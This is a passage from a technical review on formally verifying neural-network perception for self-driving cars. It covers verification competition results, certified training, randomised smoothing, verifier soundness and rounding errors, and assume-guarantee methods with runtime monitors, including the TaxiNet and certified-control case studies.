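The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the winner proved all of its properties. Some of those queries let only one pixel change, which probably leaves most of the ReLU units in a fixed state. The solved shares for the two sets of small photographs understate how often a proof would succeed on a randomly chosen image, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both sets, left out images that a basic method could already prove.

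The object detector is closer to what a car needs. The property to be proved is that, under any permitted change to the image, at least one predicted box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. But the detector is a version of YOLO with its main part replaced by a much smaller network, and its images measure 52 by 52 pixels. A camera frame in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, has about 133 times as many pixels.

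No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties, which cover three networks, three test images for each, and permitted changes of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 in every pixel value. Two of the networks recognise over 95% of German signs correctly, yet α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the properties. The result is weak evidence about sign recognition in general, because these networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to run on small computers, and the set contains only nine combinations of network and image. It does show that a network can have high test accuracy but very little robustness. In a smaller second track, four tools decided all 39 queries about a detector for Chinese traffic signs, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples, but only two input values could vary.

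### Training a network so that it can be proved

Developers can make proofs easier by changing how they train the network. Ordinary training reduces the error on each labelled image. Certified training reduces an upper limit on the error that any permitted change to the image could cause. One leading method, MTL-IBP, minimises

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{ver}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{adv}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{ver}}$ is that upper limit, calculated with interval bounds, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the error on the worst image that a quick search can find. The developer chooses the weight $\lambda$, and a higher value generally favours provability over ordinary accuracy.

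Interval bounds are the weakest method in the hand-worked example, but Kaulen and colleagues report that these bounds currently give the best results in training. The training adjusts the weights until even these crude bounds are tight. This discourages units whose effects cancel, as they do in the example. Some useful functions depend on such cancellation, which may explain part of the loss of accuracy.

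Training a network to be provably robust considerably reduces its accuracy. Conventional networks correctly classify well over 90% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Ladner and colleagues report that, with permitted changes of two brightness steps, one network trained with MTL-IBP classified 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0%. With changes of eight steps, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Proof was still not routine, as α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 5% of 60,000 queries across six networks, and on 14% for the worst network.

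Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers have often compared such methods unfairly by reporting a single setting for each. When they tuned each method across the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and provability, they found that many earlier results came from poorly tuned methods and that no method was best in every case. Recent progress also looked smaller than published claims suggested.

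In driving, lower accuracy on unaltered frames is itself a safety problem. A pedestrian detector that withstands small pixel changes but misses more people in those frames could easily make the car more dangerous.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the weights altogether. It runs the network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and takes the most common label as the answer. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and one label has a probability of at least $p>0.5$. The most common label then cannot change for any alteration of the image smaller than

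$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance $R$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The formula is exact, but the probability $p$ has to be estimated by sampling, so the certificate is probabilistic. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the label "pedestrian", then $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma=0.25$, this gives $R\approx 0.62$. An attacker could change one pixel by more than half its range without changing the label. But if the attacker spreads the change evenly over a frame of SMIRK's size, with one brightness value per pixel, the certificate covers a change of only about a quarter of a brightness step per pixel.

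The method works for networks of any size or design because it only needs to run them. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original network, so the vehicle would have to run the network many times on every frame. The 0.1% chance of error comes from the sampling and does not measure how often the car will miss a pedestrian.

Some verifiers offer a different statistical guarantee. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can use conformal prediction to estimate the range of a network's outputs from sampled inputs. Ladner and colleagues note that this method scales better to larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

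### How a proof can be wrong

A verifier is software and can contain bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tested verifiers on small networks trained to contain counterexamples that the usual searches would miss. A verifier that reports a proof for such a network must be wrong. The tests exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN had one and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. These totals include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. Agate had 955 incorrect answers, which its developer blamed on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

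False proofs are harder to catch because the organisers generally accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 queries about small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On the 100-class photograph set, ACT had proved only 35 of the 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's transformer result may be correct, but the proposers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of exposing an error.

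An assessor could have more confidence in a verifier's results if it also produced proofs that a separate, simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs may be needed more as AI writes more of the verifiers. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second in 2026 and had no incorrect answers.

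Even a flawless verifier usually models the network in exact real arithmetic, whereas the car's computer rounds. The hand-worked network satisfies $y\le 0.2$ in exact arithmetic. In common single-precision arithmetic, though, a computer stores 0.6 and 0.4 with small rounding errors and calculates their difference as about 0.20000002, which is over the limit.

A computer's result can also depend on the order of its operations, which parallel processors may vary from one run to the next. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$, which can come out as 0 or 1. They proved that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and still be wrong about the deployed one. They also built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only on particular hardware or software, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

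Proving a property with a margin protects against ordinary rounding, provided that engineers can limit the rounding error. For example, the hand-worked proof that $y$ never exceeds 0.2 leaves a margin of 0.1 if the requirement is 0.3. A margin does not protect against a network that someone has designed to exploit rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends that verifiers model the arithmetic of the deployed program, or that developers use quantised networks, which store numbers with fewer bits and can avoid floating-point arithmetic.

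Developers often quantise a network to make it smaller and faster. If they do so after verification, the proof does not cover the network in the car. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) reports that verification methods for standard networks are not sound for quantised ones. It also proves that exact verification of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification refers to individual bits. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

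One remedy is to bound the difference between the two versions' outputs. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) merges the original and compressed networks into one whose output is the difference between theirs, and calculates bounds on that output. If the compressed version of the hand-worked network could differ from the original by at most 0.05, its output could not exceed 0.25, and the requirement of 0.3 would still hold.

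The alternative is to compress the network first and verify the version that will run in the vehicle. *VeriCompress* (2022) produces small networks already trained for verification. On CIFAR-10, a full-size ResNet had 57.2% ordinary accuracy and 46.0% verified accuracy under changes of two brightness steps. A version with a fifth of the parameters reached 55.0% and 44.1%, and one with a tenth reached 51.0% and 41.5%.

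## What has been proved about driving perception

Verifiers can now handle image networks of moderate size. A useful proof about driving perception also needs a property that matters on the road and a mathematical description of the images for which the property should hold, and few studies have provided both.

### The Audi waypoint network

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, examined a network that Audi had developed as a standby system. It takes a camera image and outputs the car's next waypoint and heading. The researchers wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

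"Far to the left" is easy to write as a condition on the output, but "bending right" is as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". People can recognise a right bend, so the researchers trained a small second network, called an input property characterizer, to reproduce human labels of whether an image shows one.

The characterizer does not take the image itself. Its inputs are the values $n$ of the units in one of the Audi network's last layers, from which the remaining layers also calculate the waypoint. Let $h(n)=1$ mean that the characterizer reports a right bend, and let $g(n)$ be the resulting waypoint. The verifier then looks for an $n$ with

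$$h(n)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad g(n)\ \text{far to the left}.$$

If no such $n$ exists, no image that the characterizer labels as a right bend can cause the failure, because every image produces some $n$. The verifier can therefore ignore the earlier layers, which do most of the pixel processing and would make the problem far too large.

But the search is too broad if $n$ can take any value, or even any value that some image could produce. When the researchers allowed every pixel any value from 0 to 1, they always got counterexamples, which experts rejected because they looked nothing like camera images. The researchers therefore limited $n$ to the range of values that occurred in the training data. If one unit's value ran from −0.1 to 0.6 over the training images, the proof covered only that range. This was often still too loose, so they sometimes also limited the difference between neighbouring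 units to its range in the training data. In the car, a runtime monitor has to check that each new image stays within these limits, because the proof does not apply outside them.

With these restrictions, the researchers proved the far-left property. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight when the road bends right, and they suspected a weakness in the network itself. They did not report a running time. The data came from one segment of the German A9 motorway.

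The guarantee also assumes that the characterizer recognises every right bend, including those in unlabelled images. Cheng and colleagues offer a weaker version for an imperfect characterizer. If $\gamma$ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characterizer misses it, the guarantee holds with probability $1-\gamma$, provided that the network behaved safely on the training images. This probability can be high even when the proof omits a sizeable share of right bends. For example, if 2% of images show a right bend and the characterizer misses a tenth of those, $\gamma$ is 0.2% and the guarantee holds with 99.8% probability, but the proof leaves out one right bend in ten.

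Those omissions may also be the most dangerous cases, because the characterizer and the waypoint output depend on the same late-layer values. An image that makes the network mistake a right bend for a left one could easily cause an error in the characterizer too.

The method failed for some properties. For example, a characterizer for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the late layers discarding information irrelevant to the network's output. The method therefore suits properties of the scene that strongly affect the waypoint, such as the bend of the road.

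### Networks whose inputs have a known meaning

The specification is much easier to write if the inputs are measurements instead of pixels. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) studied a neural network that suggests how a car should move on a motorway. Its inputs are 84 numbers that describe the car's speed, the nearest vehicles and the road. They verified that the network never suggests moving left at high speed when there is a vehicle on the left.

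On a 12-core machine, finding the exact maximum leftward speed took 5.4 seconds for the smallest network and 3.7 hours for one with five times as many units per layer. The calculation timed out for the largest network, but the solver proved in about three hours that the speed could never exceed 3 m/s. The networks were trained on the same data, yet their maximum speeds ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 m/s. The proof assumes perception is correct, so it doesn't cover cases where the car's sensors miss the vehicle on the left.

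Another solution is to put an image generator in front of the perception network. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of properties of this kind from the 2026 verification competition. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle ahead of the car. The perception network then estimates the distance from the image. A verifier can treat the two networks as one with only five inputs, and try to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12, with an average time limit of about 17 minutes.

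The images were at most 64 by 64 pixels, and the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. A counterexample does not necessarily show a perception error, because the generator may have placed the vehicle at the wrong distance.

### Following a track and keeping a lane

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues tried to train a network to be provable from the start. Their robot car followed a track made of LEGO road plates. The network had 234,136 parameters. It took a 112 by 112 pixel greyscale image and output the coordinates of the track's centre. The whole dataset contained 385 images.

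They trained one version normally and another with differentiable logic, which turns a logical requirement into a penalty that training can reduce. Truth becomes a number between 0 and 1, "and" takes the smaller of two such numbers, and "or" takes the larger. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda L_{\text{logic}},$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The requirement was local robustness of the predicted centre, which should barely move.

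The second version met the requirement much more often when the researchers searched for violations, but they could not prove that either version met it. α,β-CROWN needed modification to handle a network that outputs coordinates instead of a class. Two other verifiers did not support the network's operations, one stopped with an error, and one returned "unknown" after five seconds. Another tool, NNV, did calculate bounds. For one image and pixel changes of up to 0.001, the bounds on the horizontal position were 9 to 107 in the normal version and 8 to 107 in the other, out of a width of 112. For changes of 0.01, they covered the full width. The researchers took this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the tool's approximations could also have produced such wide bounds.

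Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, got further by choosing a much narrower set of inputs. They verified small end-to-end steering networks in the CARLA simulator, on a highway and an urban road, at a constant 32 km/h. At each sampled position they rendered one clear image and another from the same spot in fog, at night or in low sun. The proof covers every blend of the two,

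$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{condition}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1,$$

so the verifier deals with one unknown number per position instead of thousands of pixels. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units, and each calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

The researchers based the property on the car's clearance in its lane, which was 67 cm on each side. By their formula, a steady steering error of about 0.84° would use up that clearance in 1.85 seconds. They counted a network as certified for a condition if the average steering change the condition caused over the route could not exceed this limit. The strength $s$ could vary by position. Excluding the clear condition, where the result is trivial, they certified 5 of 12 combinations of road, network and condition.

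All six of the verifier's highway verdicts matched the simulated test drives. On the urban road, one network stayed in its lane during test drives in fog and at night, but the verifier found patterns of varying strength that pushed the average over the limit. The test drives could not have produced such a pattern because the simulator applies fog evenly along the road, though real fog is often patchy.

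Averaging the error over the route can hide dangerous errors at a few positions. An error of three times the limit at two neighbouring positions, about three seconds of driving, could take the car out of its lane but would raise the average over the urban road's 133 positions by only 0.05 of the limit. The researchers first tried judging each network by its error at the worst position, but that rejected networks that drove well.

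They also report failures "between the test cases". For the urban network trained only on clear images, the average error in fog was 0.69 of the limit at full strength but 1.01 at 41% strength. In low sun it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at 60%. This is a good reason to check the whole range. In the test drives, the car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit, so the averaged measure missed those failures. The errors at intermediate strengths therefore do not explain the test drives, although Ghalan and colleagues suggest they do. The researchers have not yet tested the intermediate strengths by driving.

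### Object detection, segmentation and lidar

A pedestrian detector has to place a box as well as choose a label. The usual measure of how well a box is placed is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to prove that the IoU stays above a threshold. Its main case is a network that finds a runway for a landing aircraft, but a car's detector could use the same measure.

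An existing verifier first calculates how far each edge of the predicted box can move, and a second step then finds the lowest IoU (shared area divided by total area) that those movements allow. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels and each edge of the prediction can be off by one pixel. Bounding the two areas separately gives a shared area of at least 64 and a total area of at most $100+144-64=180$, so the IoU is at least about 0.36. This bound is too low because the smallest shared area and the largest total area cannot occur together. Cohen and colleagues showed that the lowest IoU always occurs with every edge at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. The worst is the 8-by-8 box, with an IoU of 0.64. If the property requires an IoU of at least 0.5, checking the 16 boxes proves it, while bounding the areas separately does not.

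The test used 40 synthetic images of one airport, each 256 by 256 pixels. When every pixel could change independently by up to 0.0004, the paper's method proved that 97% of boxes met the threshold, compared with 25% for the simpler method. At 0.0008, the 97% fell to 28%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0008 is about a fifth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The method's second step took negligible time compared with its first.

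Proofs for the detectors that cars use are still some way off. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Eramo, Fanni and colleagues, 2022) compares the YOLO detector intended for a planned electronic rear-view mirror, which has 109 convolutional layers, with the networks in the 2021 competition, which had 11. *LipSSD* (2026) describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detection models. The reduced YOLO in the 2026 competition is progress, but its property applies to the network's raw output. A complete detector then discards low-confidence boxes and merges overlapping ones, and an error in either step could still make it miss a pedestrian.

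Segmentation networks label every pixel, for example as road or pavement, so a verifier has to bound far more outputs. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that formal methods either do not scale to high-resolution images or produce bounds too wide to be useful, and that verification competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) offers a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one, which is practical for larger networks.

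Lidar has received less attention. Bukhari and colleagues review two lidar studies, one on a robot among obstacles and one on an autonomous racing car. Both verify networks that control a vehicle, not networks that detect people or cars in lidar data.

### Image changes and road hazards

The table compares road conditions with some of the changes that researchers have verified. The camera-movement queries come from the 2026 competition and concern an indoor robot.

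| Change to the image | Strength and result | Closest road condition |
|---|---|---|
| Independent change in every pixel | 0.2 brightness steps: 28% of boxes proved (Cohen and colleagues) | Very slight sensor noise |
| Same brightness change in every pixel | 2 brightness steps: 67% of boxes proved (Cohen and colleagues) | A thin cloud passing, but not a tunnel entrance |
| Camera rotation or movement | For example 0.00025° or 0.01 mm: 93 of 100 properties proved (Ladner and colleagues) | Faint vibration |
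| Blend from clear to fog, night or low sun | Full range: 5 of 12 combinations certified (Ghalan and colleagues) | Uniform fog or darkness in a simulator |

Hard braking can dip a car's nose by about a degree, 4,000 times as much as these rotations. Larger rotations are difficult to handle because rotation changes all the pixels together, but the competition's description lets each one vary separately between its lowest and highest value. The description would then include an enormous number of images that no camera could take. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set of pixel changes large enough to turn day into night has the same problem.

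Their one-number blend avoids this and could also cover a gradual change from a sharp image to a blurred one. But it needs two images that differ only in the condition. Real photographs of the same street in clear and bad weather come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and traffic differ too. The method failed on rain even in the simulator, because the simulated rain varies randomly from moment to moment. The researchers leave glare to future work.

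Occlusion is hard for another reason. When a parked van hides a pedestrian's legs, the pixels where the legs would appear can take almost any value, and the correct output may be debatable. Unusual objects are even harder for these methods to cover, because there is no original image to vary. If the training and test data contain nobody in a wheelchair, adding noise or fog to the images will not produce one.

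### Is robustness around a test image worth proving?

Bukhari and colleagues' own work led them to the familiar objection that proofs around known images give no real guarantee for unseen ones. One of the traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition recognised 96% of German signs correctly but only 82% of the corresponding Chinese signs. Even if any proofs around the German test images had succeeded, they would not have revealed that drop.

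Robustness also does not imply correctness. If someone has labelled an 80 km/h sign as 60, a proof can establish that the network gives the wrong answer for every nearby image. Some properties do not involve a correct answer. The LEGO requirement compared the network's prediction for a changed image with its prediction for the original, so a network that always placed the track centre in the same wrong corner would have met it. Ghalan and colleagues likewise measured steering against the network's own output on the clear image, and relied on test drives to check that output.

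Supporters can reply that such proofs still exclude a defined class of failures, such as losing a particular pedestrian to a small brightness change. Failed proofs can also expose weak spots. Cohen and colleagues found that, during one landing approach, the runway box became unstable when the aircraft was far away, and the guaranteed IoU was only 0.34 under a brightness change of half a step. Small boxes are inherently fragile because moving each edge of a 4-by-4 box by one pixel can reduce the IoU to 0.25. A distant pedestrian also occupies a small box, so engineers could use the same analysis to find the range beyond which a detector needs backup from another sensor.

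The reply is stronger for development than for approval. Engineers can study the specific image in a counterexample and use a failed proof to decide where to collect data or run more tests. The case for approving release depends heavily on how well the images covered by the proofs represent the road.

### Checklist for reading a verification report

In these studies, "certified" means that a calculated bound stayed within a limit, not that an authority approved anything.

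- **Property.** Find out whether it compares the output with the truth or only with the network's own earlier output. For a detector, check whether it covers the final list of objects or only the raw output. If the result is an average, ask how large an error could occur in one place.
- **Input set.** Convert the permitted change into something physical, such as brightness steps or degrees of rotation, and name the road conditions that it leaves out.
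- **Share of inputs certified.** Look for the number of inputs, how the team chose them, and separate counts of proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases. Even if a team certified all of 40 randomly chosen images, up to 7% of similar images could still fail certification (at 95% confidence). Remove trivial cases, which would raise Ghalan and colleagues' result from 5 of 12 to 9 of 16. Undecided cases are not passes: on the 45 traffic-sign properties, the tool PyRAT found one counterexample where α,β-CROWN found 36.
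- **Assumptions.** List everything that must hold for the proof to apply, such as an accurate characterizer or a realistic image generator. Each assumption needs its own evidence, and any that can fail on the road needs a monitor in the vehicle.
- **Deployed version.** Check that the verified weights, image processing and arithmetic are those in the car. Ghalan and colleagues verified small networks trained to imitate a larger one, so their results do not cover the larger one. Retraining also requires a new proof, since, as the title of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) indicates, results can vary greatly with the random starting point of training. *Hermes' Seal* (2026) proposes that a vehicle prove cryptographically that its own detector reached required scores on a set of challenge images. That would tie a result to the network in the car,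 but the result would be a test score, not a guarantee over a set of inputs.

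## Proving the vehicle safe when the network is not proved

Without analysing the network, engineers can prove that a car stays in its lane as long as the perception error is within a stated limit. They then check by other means, such as tests or a runtime monitor, that the error stays within that limit. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which a proof about one part of a system rests on a stated assumption about the rest.

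Suppose that a car must stay within 1 m of the lane centre, and that ten times a second the controller moves it back by a tenth of its estimated offset. If the true offset is $y$ and the estimate is $y+e$, the next offset is

$$y' = y - 0.1\,(y+e) = 0.9\,y - 0.1\,e.$$

If $|y|\le 1$ and the error $|e|$ is at most 0.5 m, then $|y'|\le 0.95$. A car that starts within the 1 m band therefore stays in it at every later step. Engineers call such a band an invariant. The proof uses only the controller and the car's motion, so it holds for any network that meets the error limit.

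The tolerable error depends on where the car is. At the centre of the lane, an error of 10 m in a single step would do no harm. At the right-hand edge of the band, the estimate must not put the car to the left of the centre, so it can understate the offset by at most 1 m. A single limit for the whole band would have to be 1 m, which is much stricter than necessary near the centre.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write $\langle A, M, P\rangle$ to mean that any system containing component $M$ has property $P$ if it satisfies assumption $A$. Let $M_1$ be the controller and the vehicle, and $M_2$ the sensor and the network. Then

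$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P\rangle}.$$

The combined system is safe if the assumption is enough to keep the vehicle safe and perception always satisfies it. Established methods can prove the first condition, which concerns $M_1$. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of the second, which concerns $M_2$, infeasible because it would need a precise model of the network, the camera and the surroundings. The methods below replace that proof in different ways.

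### An error abstraction built from data

Hsieh and colleagues studied a simulated electric vehicle travelling at 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) in a lane 4 m wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in a camera image, and other software then calculates the vehicle's distance from the centre and its angle to the lane. The researchers considered positions up to 1.2 m from the centre and angles up to 15°, and divided this range into a grid of 40, 80 or 160 cells.

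A linear fit for each cell relates the true values to LaneNet's estimates and captures any systematic bias. An optimiser then found how far an estimate could stray from the fitted value before it caused unsafe steering. The acceptable estimates form a circle centred on the fitted value, with a radius set by the safety requirement. Together, the circles form an error abstraction, a simple stand-in for the camera and network that may return any estimate inside the relevant circle. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, confirmed that the controller's code met the safety requirement with this stand-in. Calculating the circles for the finest grid took about 18 minutes.

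The proof applies to the real network only when its estimates fall inside the circles. Hsieh and colleagues measured how often they did, a share they call precision, on at least 300 simulated images per cell. If the measured precision is $\hat p$ on $N$ images, the true precision $p$ satisfies

$$p \ge \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 300 images and 90% confidence, the margin is 0.062. Several cells in the finest grid scored above 90%, so their true precision was probably at least 84%. That is still far from certainty. The controller acts ten times a second, so at 90% precision an estimate would fall outside its circle about once a second. One such estimate need not take the car out of its lane, but the proof no longer covers what follows.

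Precision was lowest in the middle of the lane, where the car is safest. This happened because the safety requirement did not allow the combined error in position and angle to grow. A perfectly centred car has no error, so any misjudgement increases the error. When the researchers required only that the error stay below a fixed limit, the area of low precision in the middle disappeared. Precision was still low in two corners of the grid, where the car really was close to danger. Low precision can therefore result from an unsuitable requirement rather than a poor network.

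This method moves the uncertainty to the data behind the abstraction. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that instead of verifying the network, one must now prove that the abstraction covers it. The paper offers only statistical evidence for that. The images came from a simulator with three types of road and two lighting conditions. Precision rose when the researchers tested only the two-lane road, so it depends on the mix of conditions. They warn against treating precision as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because real driving may have a different mix.

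Later methods are designed to tighten the error limits or detect when they no longer apply. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets a separate limit for each region of the vehicle's states, so large errors in one region do not loosen the limits elsewhere. Each limit holds with a chosen probability.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address changes in the environment by building a model with a range for each error probability. From this model they calculate an upper limit $\beta$ on the chance of a safety failure. They then use data from the new environment to estimate the probability, $1-\gamma$, that the model still fits. The guarantee is that, with confidence $1-\gamma$, the system is safe with probability at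 least $1-\beta$. If fog makes the camera less accurate than the model allows, $1-\gamma$ falls and engineers can see that the guarantee has weakened. The tests used an artificial waypoint task and a simulated car climbing a hill, so they are weak evidence about road driving.

An error abstraction can also help while the car is moving, when only the estimate is available and not the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) reverses the abstraction by using a second network, trained on recorded errors, to predict which true states could have produced the estimate. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of them. If the estimated distance to the car ahead is 30 m but the true distance could be anywhere from 24 to 33 m, the controller acts as if it were 24 m. In simulated cruise control, this correction prevented 33 of 45 safety violations,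 and the corrected journeys took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 violations occurred because the predicted set did not always contain the true state, which is the same gap between abstraction and network.

### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues began with the errors a vehicle can survive rather than those its network makes. Their example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35° of the line's direction.

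In the simplest version, the position can be left, centre or right and the heading can be left, straight or right, which gives nine possible estimates. The researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft, and allowed the estimates to be wrong in any way at any time. Their algorithm marks the states in which the aircraft breaks a safety rule, works backwards to the estimates that lead there, and excludes them. The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption. In the model, every perception system that satisfies this assumption keeps the aircraft safe and every one that violates it can lead to a failure, so a stricter requirement would reject some safe networks.

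If the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the line and has turned more than 12° to the right, it needs to turn left. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn it left: the correct one, one with the wrong position and one with the wrong heading. The assumption permits all three, so the network can be wrong about one of the two measurements without endangering the aircraft.

The calculation does not involve the network, so the network's size makes no difference. In the simplest version, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, and an assumption expressed only in terms of estimates had seven states. With 101 position bands, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. That calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

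Păsăreanu and colleagues could not prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, so they proposed a runtime monitor that enforces it. The monitor follows the sequence of estimates and aborts if the assumption does not allow the next one. A model checker, a program that explores every state of a model, confirmed that the monitored system never broke either safety rule.

This result holds even for a poor network. In tests on 11,108 images, when the aircraft was in the left band, one version of TaxiNet placed it in the centre band 68% of the time. The monitor still works because the modelled aircraft starts from a known position and responds to each command in exactly one way. The network's estimates determine the commands, so the monitor can in effect calculate the aircraft's position from its past commands, without relying on the camera. The guarantee therefore depends on the monitor and its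 model of the aircraft's motion. If a wheel slips or the wind pushes the aircraft sideways, the true position can differ from the calculated one, and the guarantee fails.

The monitor also interrupts normal operation. The probability that it has aborted approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. If each step had an independent 1% chance of an abort, the chance of at least one abort within 100 steps would be 63%. Stopping is often safe for an aircraft on a taxiway, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

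### Certified control

An obstacle monitor cannot rely on past commands, because it needs data about what is on the road. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that two requirements for a conventional monitor conflict. It should be simple enough to verify, but it should also brake for every real danger and nothing else. A simple lidar monitor might brake when more than a certain share of the readings are close to the car. With a low threshold it brakes for snowflakes, and with a high one it may miss a motorcycle. Software that can distinguish snowflakes from a motorcycle is much harder to verify.

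One solution relies on checking an answer often being easier than finding it. The complex perception and control software proposes an action and assembles sensor readings meant to show that the action is safe. This package is called a certificate, but it is a data message, not an official approval. A small, verified monitor checks each certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate.

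To keep driving ahead, the controller removes the lidar readings it attributes to snow and submits the rest to the monitor. Each remaining reading is evidence that nothing blocked the beam before the point of reflection. The monitor checks that every point is at least a stopping distance away, that the points span the full width and height of the lane ahead, and that the gaps between them are small enough. An obstacle larger than the gaps and closer than the stopping distance would have blocked at least one beam. If the controller mistakes an obstacle for snow and deletes its readings, it leaves a gap that is too large, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

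The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the checks correctly. The central geometric step is that any stretch of a line longer than the largest permitted gap must contain a point. They also checked this step with an automated solver for up to about 100 points.

The paper's conclusion about obstacle height still contains a small error. If neighbouring rows of points are 20 cm apart and each point may lie up to 5 cm above or below its row, the paper adds these figures and concludes that no sufficiently wide obstacle taller than 25 cm can go unnoticed. But a point in the upper row may be 5 cm too high while the one below it is 5 cm too low, which leaves a 30 cm gap, so the limit should count the deviation twice. The error is easy to correct, but it lies in the informal step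 between the verified code and the safety claim, which neither the code proof nor the solver covered.

The researchers tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti to represent snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear except for confetti. When the researchers altered the controller so that it wrongly removed plastic cables representing fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate. These tests were demonstrations and did not measure an error rate.

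This design shifts the uncertainty mainly from the network to the sensor. The monitor assumes each lidar reading is correct, so a beam that passes through a sheet of glass could provide false evidence of a clear path. Digital signatures could stop the controller from altering readings, but the lidar version did not yet include them. The safety property is also limited. It does not cover objects thinner than the gaps between readings, and the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock. A pedestrian could also step into the path a moment after the monitor finds it clear.

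In the Tempe crash, such a check would not have depended on whether the software labelled the woman a bicycle or a pedestrian. If the monitor had rejected the certificate 1.5 seconds before impact, when Uber's system first placed her partly in the car's lane, the car would have slowed from 44 mph to about 17 mph by impact. This assumes the same delay and braking as in the earlier calculation. Preventing the collision would have required predicting her path before she entered the lane.

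Jackson and colleagues also designed a certificate for lane markings. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, are a normal lane width apart and match bright edges in the image. It caught several errors in recordings from openpilot, a driver-assistance system, but it also rejected correct lines that were faded or hidden by other cars. The evidence for lanes is weaker than the lidar evidence because a lane is a social convention, and a bright line on the road is not always a lane marking.

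### Absolute and probabilistic guarantees

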